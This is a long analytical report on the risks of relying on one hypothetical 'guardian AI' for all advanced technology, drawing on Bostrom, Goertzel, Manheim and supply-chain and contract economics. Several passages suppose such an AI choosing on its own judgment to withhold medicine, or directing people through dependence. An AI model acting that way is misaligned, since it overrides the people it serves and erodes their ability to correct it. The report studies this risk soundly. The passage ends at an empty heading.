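# The risks of depending on a single AI for all advanced technology

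## What it would mean for one AI to supply all advanced technology

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI given the job of protecting humanity from dangerous technology. In one approach, called products-only release, it would do all hazardous research itself and share only the finished products, not the knowledge of how to make them. People would get advanced medicines, materials and machines without learning the science behind them, so they could not turn that science into weapons. They would also have only one provider for all of these products.

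Suppose a guardian AI discovers a medicine for a disease that otherwise kills within months, but finds that the same biology would let a small team build a plague. It releases the medicine and keeps the biology secret. Human staff at a factory make the medicine on sealed equipment that the AI designed and delivered. One component wears out after a year, and only the AI can make a replacement. The staff can load the machine, clean it and read its gauges, but neither they nor anyone they could call knows why it works.

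### Why anyone would want this

Discussion usually starts with Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make such capabilities available, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless civilisation has already left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation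 as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes", a scenario in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough for a nuclear explosion. Szilard could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Even if scientists at home kept quiet, scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap, and that giving up technological development altogether would be so harmful that it would itself count as a catastrophe.

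Products-only release is meant to avoid this bind. Research continues and people get the benefits, but they never learn how to make the technology. Bostrom suggests something similar on a small scale, with a few closely monitored providers selling DNA synthesis as a service instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. The guardian AI extends this approach to every hazardous field and becomes the only provider. An American plan of 1946 for an international monopoly over dangerous atomic activities had a related logic.

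The AI would probably have to withhold a great deal. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nielsen cites the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 warning that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. Some recipes might defeat every defence, and Nielsen argues that the only protection against those may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. In the example, that could mean closing much of human biology to human biologists.

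Even if the method worked, it would have limits. It fits the easy-nukes case best, where the danger is that too many people know how to do something. Bostrom also describes worlds in which powerful states have strong reasons to strike first, or in which millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to ruin. In those worlds the products themselves may be the problem, and the guardian would have to withhold some of them as well as the instructions for making them.

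The possibility of rediscovery is a more serious problem. If scientists can find the dangerous biology on their own, withholding it achieves little unless the guardian also stops them from looking. But scientists who are forbidden to look cannot become a second source, an independent producer of the same medicine, so the rule that makes products-only release safe also leaves humanity with one supplier.

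### What the advocates have proposed

The best-known proposal is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its purpose would be to delay the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until humanity has worked out how to make it go well. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers, and preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. This comes close to the arrangement in the example, but Goertzel does not spell out a rule that the AI should supply products without the knowledge behind them, and he expects people to continue research under the Nanny's protection.

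Goertzel answers more than a dozen objections, ranging from technical difficulty to the charge that the idea is odious. None concerns what would happen to people who had come to depend on the Nanny's goods. The closest objection, to which Goertzel replies only "Oops," is that someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the system starts, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

Although the Nanny must cede control within 200 years, it cedes control to a more intelligent AI, so humanity would exchange one provider for another. If the hard problems remain unsolved by then, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. A later academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allows for a system that would hold off the Singularity forever.

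Critics have mostly questioned whether such an AI could be built safely. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose objection appears in the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems that stand in the way of a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, anyone who assumes a trustworthy guardian is assuming that most of those problems have been solved.

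The broader hope for an AI protector also appears outside this small literature. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, identifies five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI would deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more cautious design, a "Scientist AI" that would generate hypotheses and design experiments without pursuing goals of its own. It would be a research tool and would not guard or supply the world, but, as in products-only release, some of its output would be withheld. A guardrail would block answers whose effects on the world would breach ethical guidelines.

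### When reliance becomes dependence

Everyone relies on suppliers, usually without harm. Dependence is the narrower case of relying on a very important good that the user cannot replace from another source before serious harm occurs. Whether a particular case qualifies depends on three questions.

The harm from losing a good depends on how much the good matters, whether a substitute exists, and how long replacement would take compared with how long stocks last. Losing a cure for baldness would be a nuisance, while losing the medicine in the example would kill patients. If an older drug kept four in five of them alive, the loss would be far smaller, though still grave.

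Suppose each component lasts 12 months, the factory keeps one spare, and the warehouses hold three months of doses. If deliveries stop just as the installed component is about to fail, patients have 15 months of medicine. If deliveries stop just after staff fit a new component, patients have 27 months. Suppose also that human scientists would need ten years to work out the process and build their own equipment. Patients would then go without medicine for 7.75 to 8.75 years. They would not survive that long, so owning the factory would do little to protect them.

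With ten spares instead of one, production would continue for at least ten years and the gap would close, provided the spares did not decay. A large enough stock of spares can therefore end dependence without a rival supplier. But the ten-year estimate will grow as people who once practised the relevant science retire without being replaced. It may reach twenty or forty years, and the stock has to grow to match.

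Under products-only release, people who had to make the medicine themselves would face a problem that ordinary shortages don't pose, because they would have to recover the biology that the guardian withheld as dangerous. The emergency that made a replacement necessary might also have disabled the system that kept people from building plagues.

### Four risks, and who could stop the supply

Dependence on a guardian AI could go wrong in four ways, which are easy to run together.

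- Failure of the source: deliveries stop because the AI, or something it needs in order to work, has broken down.
- Withheld supply: the provider could deliver the component and does not, for good reasons or bad ones.
- Loss of bargaining power: deliveries continue, but the buyers accept terms they would otherwise refuse, because their outside option (what they could secure by walking away) is an empty pharmacy.
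- Lock-in: leaving the provider costs more than staying, even on poor terms.

Even if a guardian supplied its customers for a century without a breakdown or refusal, they would still have lost their bargaining power. These risks also need different remedies. A stock of spares helps against a breakdown or a short embargo but does little about lock-in. Extra factories help only if they can fail separately. If fifty countries each have a plant making the medicine but all get their components from one AI, one fault can stop every plant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that when essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis raises a related worry, that technological complexity may itself make civilisation easier to break.

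It also matters who stops the supply. This might be the provider, which here means the AI and any people or state able to direct it, or an outsider who interferes with either.

| Who interrupts supply | In the example | Does it help that the AI means well? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, through breakdown | A hidden fault halts production of the component | No |
| The AI, by choice | It judges that the medicine has become too dangerous to release | Partly: it weighs the patients' lives, but may still stop |
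| People or a state directing it | A government orders it to hold back deliveries to a rival | Only if it can refuse the order |
| An attacker | Saboteurs wreck the plant or seize the controls | Not by itself |

Even a benevolent system might do what the second row describes, because a guardian exists to make such choices. Suppose it learns that a skilled chemist could work backwards from the medicine to the plague. Withdrawing the medicine might then protect billions of people and kill the patients. Goertzel's Nanny would have a strong inhibition against acts that a large majority of humanity would oppose, but this might not protect the patients, who may be a very small minority.

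Goertzel considers the fear that developers would install a secret override so that the Nanny obeyed them alone. One of his answers is that they would be afraid to, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This answer relies on deterrence, and it implies that control of the provider would be valuable enough for people to commit atrocities to get it. His other answer, an open and democratic international project, is more reassuring but requires more cooperation than the leading powers have yet shown. Nielsen makes the more general point that a perfectly obedient AI can still do enormous damage, because the danger lies in how much power it gives to whoever directs it.

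### Why good intentions do not settle the question

From here on, this report assumes that the AI means well unless stated otherwise. This grants advocates the premise that is hardest to establish, and it rules out the most familiar danger, a hostile AI that starves people into submission. The AI could still break down, be attacked, be misdirected by people, or refuse a request with good intentions.

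The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that something would be wrong even if none of these ever happened. He draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. A kind owner's pet may go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner permits it. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest it and ultimately check it, and Sparrow doubts that people could check a superintelligence.

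Sparrow holds that an AI dominates people so long as it could harm them if it wished, even if it is certain never to want to, but admits that this case strains intuitions about liberty. Readers who think freedom just means being left alone will not be persuaded. But the practical part of the argument does not depend on Pettit's theory. Sparrow expects people in this position to work at pleasing the AI, as pets do, and to find it harder to plan while wondering how it will respond. A health ministry with no other source of medicine has reason to treat whoever controls the supply the same way.

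No one would have to impose this arrangement. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily granting AIs more and more power even after solving alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its users and developers intend. Each step could be sensible on its own. For example, a human laboratory might close because the AI's medicine is better. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more cautiously that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. But they also allow that humanity could permanently lose its influence while remaining materially prosperous. On their account, then, plentiful medicine would be poor evidence that all was well, and a better test would be whether people could still change provider or do the work themselves.

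### How to judge evidence from elsewhere

Nobody has observed a world supplied by a guardian AI, so the evidence has to come from formal models and partial analogies: armies that buy from one manufacturer, countries that import their technology, and firms whose software provider has an outage. Three tests help show how useful each analogy is as evidence.

The first test for comparing past cases of dependence with this one is whether the buyers had substitutes. A country that loses one supplier and finds another within a year suffers much less than the patients in the example would. The second is how much knowledge the buyers retained. Engineers who have stopped making a part but still understand it are better placed than people who never learned how it works. The third is what the supplier needed from the buyer. A manufacturer that cuts off its only customer loses its income, which gives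 the customer some leverage. A guardian AI with its own mines, power stations and robots might need nothing that humanity could withhold.

Past buyers were usually better off on all three counts than humanity would be, so their experience will tend to understate how bad an interruption could get. But it may overstate how likely a deliberate refusal is. Human suppliers have cut people off for profit, rivalry and war. A well-meaning guardian would have none of those motives itself, although the people directing it might have all of them.

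## Models of failure when everything comes from one source

If a hundred producers each make one essential product and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, the world loses one product a year on average, and the working producers can help to restore it. If one provider makes all hundred products, with the same chance of failing, the average loss is the same, but most centuries would contain a year in which all of them stop at once.

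Formal models can help to work out when a guardian AI's breakdown would cause a temporary shortage and when it would cause a catastrophe, and how reliable a single provider would have to be for a second one not to be worth adding. They cannot predict how often the AI would break down.

### The fragile world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis mainly concerns inventions that ruin civilisation. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes how civilisation could collapse without such an invention. Useful technologies accumulate, each relying on others, until a shock brings down the whole system. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

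Manheim starts from a simple model. If a system needs every one of its parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the probability that the system fails is

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

If a system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently, its chance of working is the product of each part's chance of working. A system with ten parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time therefore fails about 9.6 per cent of the time, and one with a hundred such parts fails about 63 per cent of the time. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when one of them failed. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and a distant server that controls the irrigation. If that server fails, the neighbours may be unable to help because they may depend on it too.

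The formula covers parts that a system cannot do without, so it does not by itself justify having many providers. If a guardian AI replaced a chain of a hundred indispensable firms with its own more reliable production, the chance of failure could fall. But a second source lowers the risk because buyers can manage with either one.

Manheim argues that fragility can end in collapse only if people depend on complex systems that they cannot replace with simpler ones. They may be unable to go back because later technology relies on the complex version, or because factories have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have left. Products-only release would make replacement even harder, since for many goods humans would never have had a simpler version.

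Failures must also be rare enough for the system to become too complex for anyone to repair or replace. An earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018), calls this a "complexity overhang". Small failures bring investigations, money and repairs. Without such failures, a society may find itself four or five steps past the last point at which it could have turned back. A very reliable guardian would meet this condition better than an unreliable one. Customers who lost their supply every winter would keep stocks and old methods, but customers who hadn't missed a delivery in sixty years would probably keep neither.

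Finally, failures must spread between systems, or strike many systems together because they all rely on a single point of failure. A guardian that made everything would be a single point of failure by design. In Manheim's example, carmakers had several suppliers of metallic paint and thought they had reduced their risk, but every supplier bought its pigment from one factory, which shut down after the 2011 tsunami in Japan.

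However, Manheim also lists developments that would refute the hypothesis. Critical technologies might start to favour robustness over efficiency, resources might become abundant enough that robustness required little sacrifice, or faults might become easy to foresee. A capable and benevolent AI could conceivably bring about all three. It would also have better reasons than a company to invest in safety. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it spends too little on preventing damage to others, whereas an AI that cared about everyone would take all of that damage into account.

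Manheim's remedies partly overlap with Bostrom's, since restrictions on technological development and effective global governance would reduce both dangers. But Manheim argues that preventive policing, or having fewer people who want to do harm, would not reduce fragility, because a fragile system can collapse without anyone intending it. Manheim would have research funders invest in technologies that promote resilience and consider how the failure of each new technology might affect the rest. A guardian AI, as an extreme form of preventive policing, could protect people from the inventions that worry Bostrom but leave them more exposed to the failures Manheim describes.

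### Price is a poor guide to the cost of losing a supply

Economists have a standard rule for how much an economy loses when one producer has trouble. Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, applies to an efficient economy and a small change in productivity:

d log Y = λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Here Y is total output, Aᵢ is the producer's productivity, and λᵢ is the producer's sales divided by GDP. If an industry with sales worth 4 per cent of GDP becomes 10 per cent less productive, total output falls by about 0.4 per cent. The rule is convenient because it can be used without knowing who buys what from whom.

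Hulten's theorem, which predicts equal damage from equal shocks to producers with equal sales, is only a first approximation. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 per cent of American GDP. Equal shocks to the two are unlikely to do equal damage if the shocks are large. When a good that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises, it takes up a growing share of spending, and each further percentage point of shortage does more damage than the last.

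The oil crises of the 1970s show the size of the error. Crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of world output in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979, while its production fell 13 per cent below trend. Baqaee and Farhi calculate a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output using the original share, and 0.61 per cent using the average of the two shares. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that the theorem also fails when firms have incomplete information and costly debt, even in the special economies where Baqaee and Farhi's correction disappears.

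Spending could be even more misleading under a guardian AI. A benevolent provider might give its medicine away, so its sales would be zero even though losing the medicine would kill every patient.

Baqaee and Farhi still assume that prices adjust until supply meets demand. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, model the period before prices adjust, when a carmaker can build only as many cars as it has steering wheels. Their example is a 5 per cent shock to the $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run, the world pays about 5 per cent more for its circuits, at a cost of $25 billion. The final goods that need circuits at some stage of production are worth about $5 trillion, and in the short run a 5 per cent shortage of circuits holds up 5 per cent of them, a loss of about $250 billion.

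Their model also gives an upper limit on short-run losses. The share of GDP lost is at most the fraction of the input that is missing, multiplied by the share of GDP made up of final goods that need that input, directly or indirectly. Losses can be smaller if some manufacturers have another supplier or method. They reach the limit if all manufacturers of each good use the same inputs and the shock hits every producer of the missing input. With a single guardian, any breakdown hits every producer because there is only one, and manufacturers will all use the same inputs wherever no older method survives. If goods worth half of world output needed the guardian's components and all deliveries stopped, the world could lose half its output once stocks ran out.

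In Elliott and Jackson's scheme, an economy recovers in stages. Prices and deliveries adjust first, then workers change jobs, and finally producers adopt different technologies. A chip shortage does less damage once the remaining chips go to the most valuable uses. But if only the AI can make a component, redirecting goods or workers will not produce it, and the economy cannot recover until producers have a new technology.

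Some evidence suggests that real shocks grow in this way. Local damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake took less than 0.1 percentage points off national growth, but Vasco Carvalho and colleagues, whom Elliott and Jackson cite, estimate the total effect at 0.47 points. Japan still had other suppliers and engineers who understood the missing parts, so a guardian's customers would probably face worse.

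Elliott and Jackson also find that concentration makes disruptions less likely, because when countries specialise, there are fewer places where a disruption can start. However, each disruption does more damage.

### Networks that fail suddenly

Supply networks can seem healthy until shortly before they collapse. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model firms that each need m different inputs and have n potential suppliers for each input. Every link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x. If a fraction r of suppliers can produce, the chance that a firm can produce is

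(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Each supplier delivers with probability xr. The inner bracket is the chance that all n suppliers of one input fail, so the outer bracket is the chance that at least one delivers. Raising it to the power m gives the chance that the firm gets all m inputs. Suppliers need inputs too, so the calculation repeats at each stage of the chain.

Long supply chains almost never work when each input has only one supplier. Suppose every product needs two inputs, every link is 99 per cent reliable, and the chain has ten stages. The final producer then depends on 2,046 links, and the chance that all of them work is roughly one in a billion. If each input has two potential suppliers, the final producer can operate 99.98 per cent of the time. A guardian could avoid such failures with single suppliers by making its internal links far more reliable than 99 per cent, or it could duplicate the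 links, but it would have to do so at every stage.

Even networks with backup suppliers have a weak point, which Elliott and colleagues call a precipice. In their model, very long chains in which each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each reach it at a link reliability of about 84.4 per cent. About 86 per cent of firms can produce when reliability is 85 per cent, but almost none can when it falls to 84 per cent. A network near this threshold can survive many separate fires and strikes but still collapse when credit becomes slightly harder to get everywhere.

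A central planner would never leave the network near the threshold of collapse, because a little more spending on reliability there brings an enormous return. Independent firms may well leave it there, since each invests only for its own profit. A benevolent guardian would be such a planner, which is perhaps the best theoretical argument for making it the supplier. But the planner in the model knows where the threshold is and has many suppliers to work with. A guardian would have to find its own weak points, and every supply chain would run through it.

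### Weighing failures against leaks

Backups give little protection against common-cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures from shared root causes. A risk handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists design, manufacturer, environment and maintenance among the things that backups may share. In a backup water system at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, for instance, the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps had similar parts, and in 1998 the packing failed in both types.

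The simplest way to put this into numbers is the beta-factor model. It divides each unit's chance of failure, p, into an independent part, (1 − β)p, and a common-cause part, βp, which disables every unit at once. With n providers, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Every provider that holds dangerous knowledge is another place it could leak from. If n providers each have a yearly leak probability of q, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about nq.

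The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. They rest on four assumptions: 10 per cent of failures are common-cause, each provider has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking each year, any one provider could supply everyone, and a total failure and a leak are equally bad.

| Yearly chance that a provider fails | Number of providers | All fail | At least one leaks | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
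| 1% | 1 | 1.00% | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.31% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.21% |

If each provider has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a second provider removes most of the failure risk and adds only one more chance of a leak. A third is not worth adding, because nearly all the remaining failures have a common cause. If the chance of failure is only 0.1 per cent, a single provider is slightly safer. Even then, a combined risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to about 18 per cent over a century.

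A second provider is worthwhile when the failures it would cover are more frequent than the leaks it would add. With these values for leaks and common causes, that is true when each provider's failure rate is above about 0.11 per cent. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a second provider reduces the combined risk even if most failures are common-cause, up to a share of about 90 per cent.

The assumption that failures and leaks are equally bad matters much more. If a leak were more than about nine times as bad as a total failure, one provider would be safer than two even at a 1 per cent failure rate. A leak that much worse is easy to imagine if it reveals a recipe for a plague, which nobody can take back, and the failure is an interruption that people could survive. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, though, a failure has to be only slightly worse than a leak for two providers to be safer.

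The calculation also treats leaks as independent. If the same flaw would let thieves into both providers, the second adds less than 0.1 per cent to the risk of a leak. Two very different providers share fewer faults, but they give thieves two different sets of weaknesses to try. Many goods involve no dangerous knowledge, and for those a second provider adds no risk of a leak, so the case for a single source has to be made product by product.

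### Could a superintelligence be reliable enough?

An advocate of the guardian could object that this treats a superintelligence like a water pump. They could argue that the guardian would be far more reliable than any rival and could keep its own backups, so a second provider would add little except a risk of leaks. The illustration would support this view if the guardian and its rival each failed only 0.01 per cent of the time, because the combined risk would then be 0.11 per cent with one provider and 0.20 per cent with two.

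But a rival can be much less reliable than the guardian and still make people safer, provided it rarely leaks secrets. Suppose the guardian fails in 1 per cent of years and a human-run rival in 10 per cent, and that both figures include a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that disables both systems. They would fail together in only about 0.19 per cent of years. If each also leaks in 0.1 per cent of years, as before, the combined risk is 0.39 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the guardian alone. If the rival leaked in 1 per cent of years, the combined risk would be about 1.3 per cent, and people would be safer without it.

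It would also be hard to know how reliable the guardian was. A provider with a 3 per cent yearly chance of failure has about a one in twenty chance of getting through a century without one. People would need about 3,000 years without a failure to be 95 per cent confident, from the record alone, that the yearly chance was below 0.1 per cent. They could learn about ordinary breakdowns faster by running many copies, but they would learn little about faults that all the copies share.

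Shared design faults are also the main weakness of the guardian's own backups. Manheim notes that engineers usually back up a system with an identical or nearly identical one, whereas in nature several different species can often fill the same role. An identical copy protects against a fire in a data centre but not against an error it shares with the original. If shared errors caused half of each copy's failures, even a thousand copies would leave half the original risk.

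Even if the guardian built backups with different designs, they could still contain the same mistake. Manheim gives the example of Spectre, a group of related security flaws that affected processors throughout the industry because chip designers had all used the same technique to make them faster. Backups that one guardian designed and maintained would have even more in common than those processors did. A separate AI would share less with the guardian, but people would have to establish that it was trustworthy too, and it would need the dangerous knowledge.

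Backups in different countries may also depend on the same power equipment or chips. Elliott and Jackson cite an estimate that close to 90 per cent of the most advanced chips are assembled in Taiwan. A guardian could avoid this by making its own chips, but if only it could operate the factory, it might be impossible to restart after a total shutdown. Manheim's 2018 draft describes the same problem in a computer network that uses two protocols, each of which engineers can set up only while the other is running. If the whole network shuts down, nobody can restart it without an older version.

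People may also struggle to notice and repair faults when one AI supplies everything. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that to stay in control, people need a way to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They add that people can lose control when an AI disrupts something they need, even if the AI doesn't gain control itself. If the guardian's medicine slowly became weaker, doctors might notice that more patients were dying, but nobody could tell whether the fault was in the component, the recipe or the guardian's own measurements.

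The guardian would probably diagnose most of its faults better than any human could, except faults in its ability to diagnose, which its backups might inherit. Extra copies can deal with fires, worn parts and local attacks, so the advocate's reply is convincing for those. It is much less convincing for faults that all the copies share, which would make up most of the remaining risk.

### Stocks and recovery time

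The effect of a breakdown on people who rely on a supply often depends less on its cause than on how long it lasts. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, used this idea to build a planning tool for the carmaker Ford. For each supplier site, they compared time-to-recover, which is how long the site would need to return to full function, with time-to-survive, which is how long the rest of the system could carry on without any loss of performance. If time-to-survive is longer than time-to-recover, customers need not notice the breakdown.

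The team examined 4,534 sites. At 2,773 of them, a disruption would have had no effect on Ford's vehicle production, while at 408 it would have had a very large one. Many suppliers had a time-to-survive of less than a week. Some of the largest risks came from parts Ford spent little on, as one would expect from Elliott and Jackson's model.

According to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, Simchi-Levi considers 60 weeks of survival time far more than companies typically need and an opportunity for them to cut inventory. The patients in the medicine example have at least 15 months, which is slightly longer but still far too short for them.

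A shortage turns from an interruption into a collapse if it destroys people's ability to work on a replacement. Suppose, again as an illustration, that replacing the guardian's goods takes ten years of work at full strength and that stocks last 15 months. After that, the workforce's capacity shrinks as people fall ill and laboratories lose power. If it shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the replacement takes about 25 years. If it shrinks by 12 per cent a year, the replacement is never finished, because the remaining work exceeds all that the shrinking workforce will ever do. With three years of stocks, the replacement would be finished after about 21 years even at the 12 per cent rate.

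If a guardian supplied only a single medicine, losing it would hardly reduce society's capacity to recover. Patients would die, but universities and power stations would keep working. A guardian that also supplied the equipment for power, water and farming would be much more dangerous to lose, because the people trying to replace it would need those things too. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that early research on catastrophes often focused on hazards, such as asteroids, and neglected the world's vulnerability to them. If people depended on a guardian for everything, a fairly ordinary fault could cause a catastrophe.

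Manheim concedes in a 2018 draft that a self-sufficient group could survive an almost complete loss of food supplies. But a gradual collapse would give desperate outsiders time to find such a group and take what it had. Local stocks might fail for the same reason.

Human planners could count their stocks, but they would find it much harder to estimate how long recovery would take, because they would not know the science they had to rediscover. They could ask the guardian, but suppliers may underestimate how long they need to recover. The team at Ford therefore first calculated how long the company could survive each supplier's failure, then questioned the suppliers for which that time was short.

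## Models of bargaining power, withholding and lock-in

A guardian AI that never broke down could still hold back its goods or attach conditions to them. Economists have studied this problem among firms that come to rely on one another, and sociologists and political theorists have studied it among people and states. Most of the economic models assume a self-interested supplier, so they fit the people who might direct a guardian AI better than a well-meaning AI itself. But they also show what buyers give up when they have no other supplier.

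### Hold-up and the limits of contracts

Hold-up happens when one party makes an investment that it cannot take elsewhere and its partner then demands better terms. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses the standard example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the important impurity, and the contract does not mention it. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, so the mine can deliver high-ash coal and demand a high price for anything better. The plant has no good alternative, because bringing coal from another mine would cost too much.

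No contract can cover every such case, because neither side can foresee everything that will matter. A health ministry contracting with a guardian would be in a worse position than the power plant. Its lawyers could not list the ways a component might fall short, because nobody on their side would know how it worked.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, calculate how much one side of a contract can take from the other after the other has invested. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth $1,000 a day if the owner moved it. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut the payment to just above $3,500 and the owner will still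 accept, so $2,000 a day is at risk. Without the second publisher, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, and $3,000 a day would be at risk.

The owner can also pressure the publisher, for instance by alleging breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are difficult to disprove in court. Even a clear contract may not help, because a newspaper cannot wait for a judge while its press stands idle. The threat to stop printing therefore works although it is illegal. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses and book publishers, who can wait, usually don't. Patients who need a medicine every day are similarly vulnerable to a threat to stop supplying it.

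Firms that cheat their partners lose future business, which keeps many of them honest without lawsuits. But a provider with no rivals loses little business by treating its customers badly.

Buyers who expect hold-up may keep larger stocks or pay for standby equipment. *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (2023) models a gas supplier that has a strong incentive to promise low prices until its customer has built a pipeline and to charge monopoly prices afterwards. The customer could also build facilities for liquid gas. It would never use them if both kinds of gas sold at the same price, but they could still be worth having because they would limit what the pipeline supplier could charge.

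### Who gains from owning the factory

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to make the decisions that a contract does not cover. If a book sells unexpectedly well and the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more copies and can demand a larger share of the profit for agreeing.

In their model, both sides can see what the contract left out and can renegotiate at no cost, so the second print run goes ahead whoever owns the press. Ownership changes who gets the gains, which affects how much each side is willing to invest beforehand. Suppose a ministry must spend 60 on a factory that makes medicine worth 100 but works only with the guardian's components. If the two sides split the 100 equally after the factory is built, the ministry gets 50 and loses 10. A ministry that foresaw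 this would not build, even though building would produce a combined net gain of 40.

One remedy is to buy the supplier. If the power plant owns the mine, it can order the manager to dig low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But Hart adds that buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace the manager, who could then demand a huge salary for obeying. A guardian would be as hard to replace as that manager, because a ministry that owned the land, the building and every sealed machine in it would still need the guardian for next year's component.

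Hart and John Moore later concluded that indispensable people should own the assets they work with, because their effort matters most. By that reasoning, a guardian AI would own the factories. But the conclusion is only about maximizing the total gain, and it leaves out the danger of putting so much control in one place. The assumption that both sides know the same facts also fails here. If the guardian, or someone speaking for it, claimed that a component had become harder to make, the ministry could not check.

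### Generous terms first, harder terms later

A switching cost is the money, time and function a customer loses by changing supplier. It arises whenever the customer has invested in something that only suits the present supplier, such as learning to use its machine. A high enough switching cost locks the customer in.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain the usual result with two rival sellers and a customer who buys one unit in each of two periods. The sellers cannot promise future prices. If each unit costs c₁ to make in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing seller costs the customer s, then the prices are

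first period: c₁ − s  
second period: c₂ + s

Suppose each unit costs 50 to make and switching sellers costs the customer 30. In the second period the rival offers 50, so the first seller can charge just under 80. Both sellers know that winning the customer will bring in an extra 30 later, so they cut their first-period price to 20 to compete. The customer pays 100 in all, the same as if switching were free.

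Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, reports that in most theoretical models switching costs raise profits and reduce welfare, although there is little convincing evidence from real markets. When printers are cheap and ink is expensive, for example, people buy too good a printer and use it too little. Suppliers may raise switching costs on purpose, as Gillette did when it repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. Even fairly small frictions can matter. One study that Farrell and Klemperer cite estimated that changing brands of breakfast cereal cost households an average of $3.43, more than the price of a box of any brand.

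With a single guardian, no competitor forces down the first price or limits the second, whereas customers of today's AI companies can at least threaten to go elsewhere. The price is limited only by what people would give up rather than go without, so if the medicine is worth 200 to them, a selfish provider could charge 200 instead of 80. Generous early terms would also be weak evidence of good intentions, because a selfish provider trying to win over wary customers would offer them too.

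Switching costs would probably rise over time. In the two-period model, any increase in the switching cost s raises the later price by an equal amount. Under products-only release, s grows as human specialists retire. It also grows if hospitals, farms and power stations all adopt the guardian's standards, because a country that wanted to leave would then have to replace all the systems that must work together, or persuade other users to leave with it. Farrell and Klemperer call these collective switching costs.

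### Splitting a surplus of 100

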